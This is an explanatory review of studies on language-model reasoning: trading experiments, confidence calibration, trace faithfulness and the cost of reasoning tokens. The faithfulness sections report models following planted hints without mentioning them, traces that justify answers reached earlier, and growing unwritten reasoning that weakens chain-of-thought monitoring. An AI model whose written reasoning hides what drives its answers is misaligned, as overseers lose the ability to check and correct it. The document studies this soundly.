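A better estimate is useful only if it leads to a better decision. Chen and Wang (2026), in *The Price of Thought*, tested this with simulated share trading, changing the amount of reasoning and nothing else. On each of 241 trading days in 2024, a model received information on 100 heavily traded American shares, in batches of 25. It scored each share from −1 to 1 according to how well it should do over the next five trading days, and stated its confidence in each score. A program then turned the scores into trades:

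1. It multiplied each score by 0.5 + 0.5*c*, where *c* is the model's confidence. A score of 0.8 with a confidence of 0.5 becomes 0.6.
2. It ranked the shares, bought the top ten, and bet against the bottom ten by short selling, which makes money when a share falls.
3. It held these positions for five days and deducted 0.1% of the amount traded each time it bought or sold.

Because the program bets equally on rises and falls, a general rise in the market does not count as skill. More reasoning can change many scores without changing the trades, since the program trades only the top and bottom ten.

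The models were DeepSeek-Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each received three kinds of information: numerical data such as past returns and trading volume, news articles, and similar articles with names and dates removed, which makes it harder for a model to identify a company and recall what happened to it in 2024.

All three models ran with low reasoning effort and with their lowest available setting, which was no reasoning for DeepSeek and GPT and minimal reasoning for Gemini. That makes nine comparisons. The table shows how much low effort changed the daily return after trading costs, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), with the 95% confidence interval in brackets:

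| Model | Numerical data | News | News without names |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | +6.2 (−7.2 to 19.6) | +0.4 (−9.0 to 9.8) | +1.4 (−6.8 to 9.7) |
| GPT | +3.5 (−2.5 to 9.6) | −0.6 (−5.9 to 4.7) | 0.0 (−4.3 to 4.4) |
| Gemini | +0.8 (−6.2 to 7.7) | −0.1 (−8.1 to 7.8) | −1.1 (−8.4 to 6.2) |

Chen and Wang decided in advance that a gain of 0.25 basis points a day would be worth having. Every interval includes both zero and that threshold, so they call all nine results inconclusive.

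This does not show that reasoning has no effect. Over 250 trading days, the interval for DeepSeek with numerical data runs from a loss of about 18 percentage points a year to a gain of about 49, and either would matter to an investor. To show that reasoning makes no practical difference, a study would need an interval that lies entirely close to zero.

Share prices are too noisy for any realistic test to measure the effect of reasoning to within 0.25 basis points. The narrowest interval in the table extends about 4.3 basis points on either side of the estimate, and shrinking that to 0.25 would take about 300 times as much data, or three centuries of trading. The experiment produced more than 800,000 predictions, but each day's predictions all feed into a single portfolio, so each comparison rests on 241 daily differences in return. Reasoning lowered DeepSeek's return with numerical data by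 10.0 basis points a day in the first half of the year and raised it by 20.7 in the second half.

With so much noise, some comparisons will favour reasoning by chance. Chen and Wang also tried portfolios with different numbers of shares, which gave 36 combinations of model, information and portfolio size. One showed a clear benefit from reasoning. If reasoning had no effect, 36 tests would still produce about one such result on average, because each has a 2.5% chance of a false positive.

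Models also give different answers when they run twice on the same input. To measure this, the researchers chose 48 of the dates and ran every task on them three times. These are the effects of low effort for news without names:

| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | −7.5 | −9.3 | −10.2 | −9.0 (−16.2 to −1.8) |
| GPT | +5.8 | −6.7 | −2.4 | −1.1 (−5.2 to 3.0) |
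| Gemini | +1.8 | +7.9 | −0.6 | +3.0 (−3.4 to 9.4) |

The first GPT run alone would have suggested that reasoning helped. All three DeepSeek runs suggest that reasoning hurt, and the interval excludes zero. But the first run is just the answers from the full-year test, limited to these 48 dates. Those answers showed a loss of 7.5 basis points on these dates and a gain of 1.4 over the whole year. Repeating the runs reduces the effect of chance in the model's answers, but the result could still depend on which dates were chosen.

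DeepSeek also ran at high and maximum reasoning effort. On the 48 dates, neither setting did better than running the model without reasoning, whichever of the three kinds of information it received. With ordinary news, maximum effort did better than high effort.

The amount of reasoning varied greatly between models. At low effort, GPT used about 92 reasoning tokens per batch, or fewer than four per share, so its results are almost no evidence about long reasoning. DeepSeek averaged about 22,000 tokens per batch across its three reasoning settings, which makes it the better test.

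The news and prices may also have contained little that any model could use, however much it reasoned. Thousands of investors study the same information, and 13 of the 18 portfolios in the main comparison lost money on average after costs. Chen and Wang recommend the lowest reasoning setting as the default for this kind of task, because reasoning adds cost without a proven benefit.

### Does reasoning improve a model's confidence?

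Researchers can test a model's confidence without waiting for events by asking it to rate its confidence in answers they can already check. The published conclusions seem to conflict. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts on six sets of questions. The models chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model was better calibrated on every measure.

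The count may be slightly off, because two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, have identical figures throughout the results, which suggests a copying error. But the other models show the same pattern. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, an ordinary Qwen model got 71.8% right and had a calibration error of 0.129. A version trained on R1's traces got 72.7% right with an error of 0.042. Its accuracy was almost the same, but its stated confidence matched its accuracy much more closely. The ordinary model gave a confidence of about 85% or 95% on more than four fifths of the questions.

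To test whether the reasoning itself made the difference, Yoon and colleagues made the R1-trained model answer without its reasoning trace, and its calibration error rose from 0.042 to 0.150. When they cut traces short at various points, calibration improved steadily as more of the reasoning was kept, while accuracy changed little. In one trace, the model's confidence in the name of an Athenian statesman rose when another of his reforms came up, fell when Pericles came up as an alternative, and rose again when Pericles was ruled out.

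Considering alternatives seems to be the important part. When another model edited the traces to keep only the steps that supported the final answer, the calibration error was 0.161, about as bad as with no trace. A reader who sees only arguments for one side would probably become overconfident too. Adding "Wait" to make the models continue, as in the budget-forcing experiments, brought no reliable further improvement.

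Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, reached the opposite conclusion. They took 300 statements from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC's authors label such statements with low, medium, high or very high confidence. The researchers removed the labels and asked models to guess them, giving Gemini 2.5 Flash a range of reasoning budgets:

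| Reasoning budget (tokens) | Labels guessed correctly |
|---|---|
| 0 | 41.7% |
| 64–192 | up to 45.0% |
| 768 | 35.7% |
| 24,576 | 41.7% |

The model also became more overconfident at first. Its average label was 6% too high without reasoning and 21% too high with a budget of 384 tokens. On a second task, guessing how experts had classified possible causes of cancer, its accuracy fell from 66.9% to 62.4% as soon as it began to reason.

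These results are weak evidence for the claim that larger budgets consistently impair calibration, because they come from one model and the curve is uneven. On the climate statements, accuracy was the same at the largest budget as with no reasoning, and the early gain of 3.3 points amounts to ten statements.

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* has a similar title but provides even less support. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) gave 47 trick questions to Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary model, using four prompts that asked for increasing amounts of reasoning. Calibration error was 0.044 with no reasoning, rose to its highest value of 0.104 with a little, then fell to 0.050 with a medium amount and 0.015 with the most.

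Even these figures are doubtful. Only 42% of the replies in the experiment were usable, and a model that is unsure may be more likely to give an unusable reply. Hiremath and Hiremath also report that the model's average confidence without reasoning exceeded its accuracy by 0.49. If both figures come from the same answers, the expected calibration error can't be smaller than that gap, so an error of 0.044 would be impossible. The gap fell to about 0.25 with the most reasoning, which again suggests an improvement.

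### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the difference between turning reasoning on and adding more of it. Yoon and colleagues found a large benefit from turning it on and no reliable benefit from adding more. GPT-5.5's forecasting score also rose most between no reasoning and some. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared effort levels in models that were already reasoning and found that they became more overconfident with more effort, especially on questions they got wrong.

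That last comparison needs care because the set of wrong answers changes with reasoning effort. More reasoning may correct the mistakes that are easiest to notice and leave those in which the model is most confident. Average confidence in wrong answers would then rise even if the model's confidence on each question stayed the same. This effect does not explain an increase in overconfidence across all questions.

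The distinction cannot explain every result, since Gemini's labels for the climate statements got worse within the first few hundred tokens. The difference in reference standards probably matters more there. Yoon and colleagues compared a model's confidence with its own success rate, whereas Lacombe and colleagues compared a model's guess with the confidence of climate scientists and did not score how sure the model was of that guess. A model could correctly rate its guess as uncertain and still get the label wrong. The task mainly tests knowledge of how much evidence supports each statement.

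Their experiment with web search fits this explanation. With search, Gemini 2.5 Flash guessed 88.3% of the labels correctly, nearly twice its best result from reasoning alone. The IPCC's reports, including the labels, are online, so the model may have found many of the answers. When Hobor and colleagues let models search for statistics that nobody had published in that form, the models' estimates got worse overall, although that trial was small.

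The effect of extra tokens also depends on how the model uses them. Mei and colleagues had models reread a finished reasoning trace, look for flaws and then state their confidence in the answer. This improved calibration in o3-mini and R1 but worsened it in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Confidence and declining to answer

The kind of question seems to matter as well. Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, asked ordinary and reasoning models to write out their steps and state their confidence. The reasoning models were much better calibrated on maths, science and logic puzzles. On factual questions, the results were mixed. These are the expected calibration errors for two pairs of models:

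| Questions | Ordinary Qwen, 32 billion weights | The same base model, trained on R1's traces | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition maths) | 0.752 | 0.240 | 0.570 | 0.136 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 0.411 | 0.217 | 0.354 | 0.082 |
| SimpleQA (facts) | 0.623 | 0.702 | 0.515 | 0.324 |

On maths, much of the improvement in calibration comes from higher accuracy. The ordinary Qwen model solved only 9.7% of the AIME problems, while the R1-trained one solved 65.7%. Even if both models had reported near-certainty on every answer, the R1-trained one would have been far better calibrated.

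The smaller model's worse result on SimpleQA appears to conflict with the gains that Yoon and colleagues found on factual questions. SimpleQA is much harder than TriviaQA, and both Qwen models answered less than 8% of it correctly. The scoring also favoured the ordinary model, because Zeng and colleagues measured calibration on factual questions only where a model had attempted an answer. A model that declines the questions it finds hardest keeps many of its likely errors out of the calculation.

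The ordinary models declined far more often. This is how many times each model said that it did not know, on SimpleQA and a second set of factual questions combined:

| Size or family | Ordinary model | Trained on reasoning traces | Reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion weights | 1,136 | 102 | 103 |
| 32 billion weights | 2,492 | 76 | 63 |
| DeepSeek | 480 | not tested | 81 |

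Accuracy on the two sets rose by at most about two points for the 32-billion-parameter models, so most of their additional answers must have been wrong. R1 is a partial exception because it also answered noticeably more SimpleQA questions correctly than V3 did.

Training probably explains this better than the number of tokens, since all the models wrote out reasoning before they answered. The ordinary models had general training on how to respond to users, which can teach a model to admit ignorance. Reasoning training that rewards only correct final answers favours guessing over saying "I don't know", because a guess is sometimes right.

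## Experiments on whether the written reasoning produces the answer

Calling a reasoning trace System 2 thinking implies that the model reaches its answer by working through the written steps. A rival account is that the network often computes its answer in the first few passes and the rest of the trace justifies it, much as Wason and Evans thought their participants justified their choice of cards. R1's training is consistent with both accounts because it did not reward the steps themselves.

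### What each account predicts

Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. They have several ways to test this, and the two accounts predict different results:

| Test | If the written steps produce the answer | If the trace justifies an answer the model already has |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the trace short and make the model answer | Early answers are often wrong and improve as the trace grows | Early answers match the final one |
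| Corrupt or replace a step | The answer changes | The answer stays the same |
| Plant a hint in the prompt | If the hint changes the answer, the trace mentions it | The hint changes the answer, but the trace gives other reasons |
| Read the answer from the network's internal activity | It appears at about the same point as in the text | It appears long before |

None of these tests is decisive. A model that keeps its answer after someone corrupts a step may have corrected the error. If an early answer matches the final one, the model may have used the rest of the trace to check it. The written reasoning can also produce a model's answer on some questions but not on others.

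### Planted hints and resampled steps

In early tests from 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues altered chains of thought, for example by cutting them short, and found signs that the written reasoning may be unfaithful, especially in larger models. The same year, Miles Turpin and colleagues planted hints, such as a remark that an expert favours option B, and found that models often followed a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) summarises both results.

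Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) found the same with reasoning models. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning at first made traces more faithful in the Anthropic study, but that the improvement levelled off before the traces became fully reliable.

A hint test gives only one result per response, and few real prompts contain such a hint. Du and colleagues instead measured the effect of every step. They stopped a response after each step, had the same model finish it 50 times, and recorded the share of completions that reached the original answer. A step's "advantage" is the change in that share from the previous step. In a geometry problem, one step that raised the possibility of a mistake left the share unchanged. A later step with almost the same wording uncovered a sign error and raised the share from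 about 52% to 94%, an advantage of 0.42. They call a step consequential if they are at least 95% sure that it shifted the share by more than 10 percentage points.

They then combined this with a hint. They gave Qwen3-1.7B, with its reasoning on, 100 personal stories in which most readers thought the author was in the wrong, and added a hint that the author was not. The model gave the hinted verdict 37% of the time without the hint and 95% of the time with it. At least one step was consequential in 58% of the responses without the hint and in 15% of those with it. So in most of the responses with the hint, nothing the model wrote affected the verdict, including any step that mentioned the hint. This is one small model on one kind of moral judgement, but the result is what the rival account predicts.

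Outside hint tests, a lack of consequential steps is harder to interpret, because the model may still need the written reasoning. In the shell game, a model that never loses track of the ball will reach the right cup from any point in its trace. No step then has an advantage, even though the model could not find the ball without writing the positions down. Du and colleagues acknowledge this with a similar example from logic.

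The same problem affects one of their conclusions. On maths problems, the share of responses that were likely, from the first step, to end correctly rose from 24% with reasoning off to 61% with it on. They infer that reasoning mode helps mainly because the model has effectively solved more problems before it starts writing. But the chance of success at the first step includes the effect of all the reasoning the model will go on to write, so a high chance doesn't show that the model could succeed without that reasoning.

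### Reading the answer from inside the network

Boppana and colleagues trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict the model's final choice among four options from its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes each token. A probe that used the activations from a single token did little better than guessing, but one that combined the activations from all the tokens so far worked well.

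They compared the probe with two other methods at each point in the trace. One cut the trace there and forced the model to answer, as in the experiments on overthinking. The other had Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text so far and report which option the model had settled on, if any. They tested R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on questions from GPQA Diamond and a cleaned-up version of MMLU.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the trace, long before the reader could tell what the answer would be. On GPQA, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. The researchers summarise this as the difference between how fast the reader's accuracy rises over the trace and how fast the other method's does. A value near zero means that the text and the model's internal state progress together:

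| Model and test | Probe compared with reader | Forced answer compared with reader |
|---|---|---|
| R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| R1, GPQA Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast is sharp for R1 but only moderate for GPT-OSS, whose shorter traces also make its figures noisier. MMLU questions mostly test recall, while GPQA questions take several steps, so the two tests differ in kind as well as difficulty. Comparing models on the same MMLU questions removes that difference. Across R1 and four smaller models trained on its traces, the probe could generally find the answer earlier in the trace for larger models. For the smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) similarly finds that a model's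 early internal states may contain the gist of the answer on simple tasks, but not a precise plan.

Two of R1's traces show the difference. Asked what the term "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe gave the final answer more than 90% confidence from the beginning, and that confidence never changed. The other question was about the output of a line of code in Python 3. The probe at first favoured the answer that is correct for Python 2. At step 38, the model compared the two versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer.

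Words like "wait" sometimes reflect real reconsideration. Boppana and colleagues had a model label the steps in which R1 reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realisation. These made up 2.0% of steps in the 215 MMLU traces where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, compared with 4.5% in the other 307. The abstract describes them as occurring "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in confidence, which overstates a roughly twofold difference. On MMLU, R1 tended to reconsider after its internal confidence had shifted, while in GPT-OSS the written change tended to come first.

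If the model reaches its answer early, a provider can save tokens by stopping the trace there. When the researchers stopped R1 once the probe's confidence reached 95%, they saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA, a threshold of 80% saved half of the tokens with the same relative loss of accuracy. With that loss, a model that got 90% right would get about 87%, so the removed tokens were mostly, but not entirely, redundant. Users of commercial models cannot do this because the probe needs access to the network's activations.

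### Whether readers can tell which steps mattered

Fluent traces can make a judge more likely to accept wrong answers. Du and colleagues tested whether a judge can identify the steps that made a difference. Their main test used Qwen3-1.7B's responses to maths problems. The model's reasoning mode was off, but it still wrote dozens of steps per answer, and fewer than 2% of them made a difference.

Four Qwen models, with up to 32 billion weights, rated how much each step had changed the chance of reaching the final answer. The larger ones did better than chance, but even the best scored about nine times lower than the highest score the researchers thought achievable. (That ceiling is below a perfect score, because 50 continuations give only an estimate of each step's effect.)

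Training the judges for the task helped, mostly on responses that ended in a wrong answer. Of the 0.5% of steps that the better critics ranked highest in those responses, 55% to 60% were consequential, close to the ceiling of about 61%. In responses that ended correctly, 8% to 16% were, against a ceiling of 72%. Du and colleagues suggest that some of the success on wrong answers may come from critics learning to flag last steps, since the small model often made up a wrong answer there.

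The same gap between right and wrong answers appeared in responses from the larger Qwen3-8B and in responses written with reasoning mode on. The study did not test human readers, but the geometry example shows why the task is hard for anyone. Two sentences expressing the same doubt had entirely different effects, depending on what the model was otherwise likely to write next, which readers can't see in the text. This is a problem for developers who reward individual reasoning steps for looking useful.

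### Training on traces from the wrong problem

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested the link between reasoning and answer by training small transformers from scratch to find a path through a maze on a 30 by 30 grid. The reasoning traces used in training came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* gives each square a score *f* = *g* + *h*, where *g* is the number of moves taken to reach it and *h* is the distance still to go, ignoring walls. A square four moves from the start, and three columns and two rows from the goal, scores 4 + 5 = 9. A* always explores the square with the lowest score next. Each line of a trace records one operation of the algorithm, so a program can check whether the whole trace is valid.

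One model learned from mazes with their solutions only, and another from mazes with correct traces and solutions. A third learned from swapped traces: each maze came with its own correct solution but with the trace of a different maze. All three trained on 500,000 mazes without loops. The table shows how often they found a legal path in new mazes:

| Test mazes | Solutions only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
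|---|---|---|---|
| Same type as in training | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| No loops, many short dead ends | 6.9% | 83.2% | 85.0% |
| No loops, long corridors | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Caves with loops | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Randomly placed walls | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The model trained on swapped traces did about as well as the one trained on correct traces, even though it never wrote a valid trace for the maze it was solving. When the training mazes had randomly placed walls instead, the model trained on swapped traces scored 89.1% on new mazes of that type, against 56.2% for the one trained on correct traces.

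Reinforcement learning did not strengthen the link between traces and answers either. It raised the accuracy of the correct-trace model for random walls from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its right answers that came with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In another experiment, the researchers varied the share of traces they swapped. Accuracy fell when the share was small and recovered as it approached 100%. *Position* (2025), an essay from the same line of work, takes this as a sign that models need a consistent pattern in the traces more than a meaningful one.

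Across all the test mazes, the length of the model's traces was a poor guide to difficulty and had almost no correlation with the length of A*'s traces. On mazes of the type the model had trained on, the two lengths had a rank correlation of 0.98, but this match disappeared on unfamiliar mazes.

A trace can help because its steps give reasons for the answer, or because each extra token gives the network another pass in which to work. The swapped-trace model cannot have relied on the steps as reasons, because they described a different maze. It may have used the extra passes to work on the real maze internally. But the benefit may also have come from training, because each trace adds thousands of tokens about squares, walls and neighbours that the solutions-only model never saw. Accuracy alone cannot separate these explanations. A check from Tong and colleagues' logic experiment would help.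 They trained a model on proofs, then taught a copy to answer directly.

It is also unclear how far the result extends. Valmeekam and colleagues report largely consistent results with Qwen3-8B, a model first trained on text in the usual way, but its swapped traces seem to have done no better than solutions alone on four of the five types of maze. In other work, the content of traces does matter. When Yoon and colleagues removed the steps that considered other answers, models became about as overconfident as they were with no trace.

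The content of reasoning tokens can be part of the computation. In the shell game, "4, 4, 5, 1" is not an argument, but the model needs the correct numbers to get the answer right. Another paper that Du and colleagues cite describes reasoning tokens as an external store for the state of a computation, which fits this example. Such notes can be necessary for the model's answer and still mislead a reader who takes them for an explanation.

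### Slow reasoning that becomes fast

In De Neys's theory, people who practise a calculation for years come to know the answers intuitively. *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024), by researchers at Meta, tests a similar idea with language models. A model first answered questions by slow methods, such as rephrasing the question before responding. The researchers kept the answers it gave consistently, discarded the intermediate text, and trained the model to give those answers directly. With several methods, the new direct answers were better than the old ones and required less computation than the slow procedure. However, the training did not work well for chain of thought on school maths problems. *Thinker* uses a milder version of the idea in its last training stage, which condenses a long solution into a short one.

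Direct answers also improve without anyone distilling traces into them. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied this at OpenAI. They found that models reason better without a chain of thought when the base model, the network before any training as a chatbot or reasoner, has a lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

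perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*)

where *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and *N* is the number of tokens. If every such probability is 1/4, the perplexity is 4, and if every one is 1/2, it is 2. A likely reason for the link is that good prediction sometimes requires working out a result in a single pass. To predict the number after an equals sign, for instance, the network has to do the sum.

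Some changes in architecture have the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a LessWrong post, gives the example of GPT-6 Astra, which is reportedly a looped transformer. Such a network sends each token through the same layers several times, which adds sequential steps without adding text. The post also collects evidence that perplexity and unwritten reasoning are correlated. The correlation does not show whether perplexity, model size or the amount of training data matters most, because models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger and trained on more text.

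The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to the institute's figures, cited in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), without writing out any steps GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models working the same way could solve only problems that would take the student up to about 6 minutes.

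### Where written reasoning still pays

As a model gets better at answering a question directly, a reasoning trace adds less. Suppose a 2,000-token trace raises an older model's accuracy on a question from 55% to 90%, and a newer model's from 88% to 92%. The older model uses about 5,700 tokens for each additional right answer (2,000/0.35), and the newer one uses 50,000 (2,000/0.04). On a harder question, the newer model may gain far more from a trace than the older one did, because the older model failed with or without it. As models improve, questions therefore have to be harder for written reasoning to be worth the extra tokens. Some questions will still benefit from it, because a model can only carry out a limited number of sequential steps in a single pass.

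Measurements of the benefit of reasoning therefore go out of date. Sprague and colleagues found large gains on school maths with 2024 models, but a current model may answer many of the same problems directly. Their finding that chain of thought helped little on knowledge questions will probably last longer, because neither written reasoning nor a better single pass can supply a fact the model never learned.

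Users cannot tell from a trace whether they needed to pay for it. R1's trace read as though the model were still deciding what "New World Order" meant when its answer was already settled. Users can learn more by running a sample of their own questions at low and high effort and comparing the answers, then repeating the comparison when the provider releases a new model.

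## Cost and accuracy records of reasoning models in use

A longer reasoning trace can raise accuracy and still be a poor use of money if spending the same amount another way would produce more right answers. Providers publish prices per token, and researchers have recorded the cost of running models on whole sets of tasks. Most of these records compare different models, not different amounts of reasoning, but they show what users pay and the accuracy they get for it.

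### How providers charge for reasoning

Providers set one price for the tokens a model reads (input) and a higher price for the tokens it writes (output). They charge for the reasoning trace at the output price, even when they hide it from the user. The bill for one question is

input price × tokens read + output price × (reasoning tokens + answer tokens)

*The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AIME problem about a lottery that both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash solved. GPT-5.2 wrote 461 reasoning tokens and a 562-token answer, which cost about 1.4 cents at $14 per million output tokens. Gemini 3 Flash's price was $3 per million, but it wrote 11,749 reasoning tokens and a 586-token answer, which cost about 3.7 cents. Judging by the prices and the answers alone, a user would have expected Gemini 3 Flash to cost less than a quarter as much as GPT-5.2.

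The price per token usually stays the same at every effort setting, so more effort costs more because the model writes more tokens. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) lists one price for each GPT-5.6 model across all effort settings, and one price for Grok 4.20 with or without reasoning. In *The Reasoning Tax*, Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026) found that reasoning tokens made up a median of 94.7% of the total cost when models reasoned.

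Users also pay when a model's reasoning uses up the whole output allowance before it reaches an answer. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) reports that this happened to Claude Sonnet 5 on one AIME problem in preliminary tests.

### How much cheaper reasoning has become

In September 2026, OpenAI still listed o1 at $60 per million output tokens, while o3 cost $8. OpenAI had cut o3's price by 80% since its release.

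In December 2024, ARC Prize reported that an early version of o3 had scored 75.7% on the ARC-AGI puzzles, and 87.5% with about 172 times the compute. That is a gain of about 5 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute, assuming each tenfold increase adds the same amount, as it roughly did for o1. Most of the extra compute went into answering each puzzle many more times, so the result is little evidence of whether longer traces improve accuracy.

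By July 2026, high scores on competition maths cost a few cents per problem. Moon ran three models on the 30 problems of that year's AIME:

| Model and effort setting | Right answers | Average cost per attempt | Most expensive attempt | Cost per right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, default (medium) | 28 of 30 | 2.3 cents | 8.9 cents | 2.5 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5, default (high) | 137 of 150 | 7.0 cents | 53.3 cents | 7.7 cents |
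| Claude Sonnet 5, high on request | 139 of 150 | 8.0 cents | 58.7 cents | 8.7 cents |
| Claude Fable 5, default (high) | 30 of 30 | 21.6 cents | $1.99 | 21.6 cents |

At o1's price, 2.3 cents would buy fewer than 400 output tokens. DeepSeek's R1 averaged 8,793 tokens on competition problems from 2024, and a trace of that length would cost 53 cents at o1's price. If o1's traces were about as long, the cost per problem has fallen more than twentyfold, from 53 cents to 2.3 cents, while accuracy has risen from o1's 74% on the 2024 exam to Terra's 93%. This comparison is rough because the exams differ.

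The last few right answers are still expensive. Fable 5 cost $5.78 more than Terra for the whole exam and solved two more problems, or $2.89 for each extra solution. Each model had only one attempt per problem, so the difference of two could be due to chance.

The two rows for Sonnet 5 should match because, according to Anthropic's guide *Effort*, requesting high effort, the default, has exactly the same effect as leaving the setting out. Yet attempts that requested high effort cost 15% more on average, and the 95% interval for the difference, 0.2 to 2.0 cents per attempt, excludes zero. The median costs were almost equal, at 4.2 and 4.1 cents, so a few very long traces probably caused most of the gap. Someone comparing two different effort settings this way could easily mistake such a gap for an effect of effort.

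### Why a low list price can mean a high bill

Chen and colleagues compared eight models on tasks including maths, science, programming and factual questions. They call it a price reversal when the model with the lower listed price costs more to run on a task. In the first version of their paper, this happened in 21.8% of 252 comparisons. In the revised version, they added agent tasks and replaced GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4, and the share rose to 32%. Gemini 3 Flash's listed price was 80% below GPT-5.4's, but its total bill was 38% higher.

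Differences in reasoning length explain most of the reversals. In the first version, Gemini 3 Flash wrote about 208 million reasoning tokens and Claude Opus 4.6 about 24 million on the same tasks. When Chen and colleagues left reasoning tokens out of the bills, the average number of reversals among the 28 model pairs fell from 6.1 to 1.8 per task. In agent tasks, some models also take up to ten times as many turns as others.

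In the largest price reversal, Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Claude Haiku 4.5 on a test of general knowledge despite a lower listed price, but Chen and colleagues had not turned on Haiku's reasoning. On the same test, Gemini 3 Flash cost 6.2 times as much as GPT-5.2, which did reason. The researchers also ran each model at only one reasoning setting and analysed cost separately from accuracy, so the models that cost less may also have been less accurate.

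Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* reports that open-weight models used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones, and up to ten times as many on simple knowledge questions. In *Organizing LLM Inference for Aggregate Predictions from Behavioral Data* (2026), the same 80,000 judgements cost between $37 with a Gemini model and $235 with a Qwen model. Reasoning made up 70% to 90% of Qwen's output and almost none of Claude Sonnet's. Making the judgements in batches cut Qwen's cost to $74, so how a user organises the work can affect cost as much as the choice of model.

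Even with a single model, the cost of one question is hard to predict. Chen and colleagues ran each of 60 AIME problems six times on three models. The largest ratio between the longest and shortest runs on the same problem, measured in reasoning tokens, was 9.7 for GPT-5 Mini, 2.9 for GPT-5.2 and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash. On average, the standard deviation between runs was 29% of the mean for that problem. This matters most to someone who needs a firm price for one question, since random variation of that size would change the total for 100 questions of similar cost by only about 3%.

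Models that cost more to run are often more accurate. *Physical Reasoning in Large Language Models is Shaped by Human Language* (2026) tested 17 models on ranking the possible shapes of molecules, and differences in cost accounted for 82% of the variation in accuracy. There were exceptions, such as Gemini 3.6 Flash, which scored 0.34 for $26, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.30 for $49. Stronger models also tend to have both higher prices and longer traces, so the correlation does not show how more reasoning would affect any one model's accuracy.

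For organisations that run open models on their own hardware, the cost per token depends on how much they use it. Wani and colleagues estimate that a large Qwen model costs $0.14 per million tokens on a server that is always busy, compared with $3.60 from a cloud provider. The three researchers work for Lenovo, which sells servers. If the server costs the same whether busy or idle, running the Qwen model on it becomes cheaper than using the cloud once it is busy about 4% of the time, compared with about 50% for Gemma 4 31B, another model in their study.

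### What more effort did for agents

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports both the cost and the accuracy of agents. It covers nine models on nine benchmarks in programming, web browsing, scientific work and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000.

In Kapoor and colleagues' tables, higher reasoning effort reduced accuracy in slightly fewer than half of the comparisons (17 of 36), left it unchanged in 4 and raised it in 15. The average change was a gain of 0.4 percentage points. In their abstract, however, they write that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, and they kept that abstract for the version published at ICLR in 2026. In their results section, they report "equal or lower accuracy" in 21 of 36 comparisons, a count that includes the 4 with no change.

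That average combines two kinds of comparison. For three Claude models, the researchers compared no reasoning with a "high" setting, which meant only 4,096 tokens in the software they used. Accuracy rose in 9 of these 24 comparisons and fell in 13, with an average loss of 1.4 points. For OpenAI's o4-mini, they compared low effort with high effort. Accuracy rose in 6 of 12 comparisons and fell in 4, with an average gain of 4.1 points. Most of that gain came from two benchmarks, one on programming problems and one on reproducing the results of scientific papers.

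Chance could explain many of the individual results. The researchers could afford only one run for most combinations, and several benchmarks have 50 tasks or fewer. If an agent succeeds on about half of 50 tasks, its score has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The largest drop, from 54% to 32% for Claude Opus 4.1 on airline customer service, would be unusual in a single comparison but is less surprising as the most extreme of 36.

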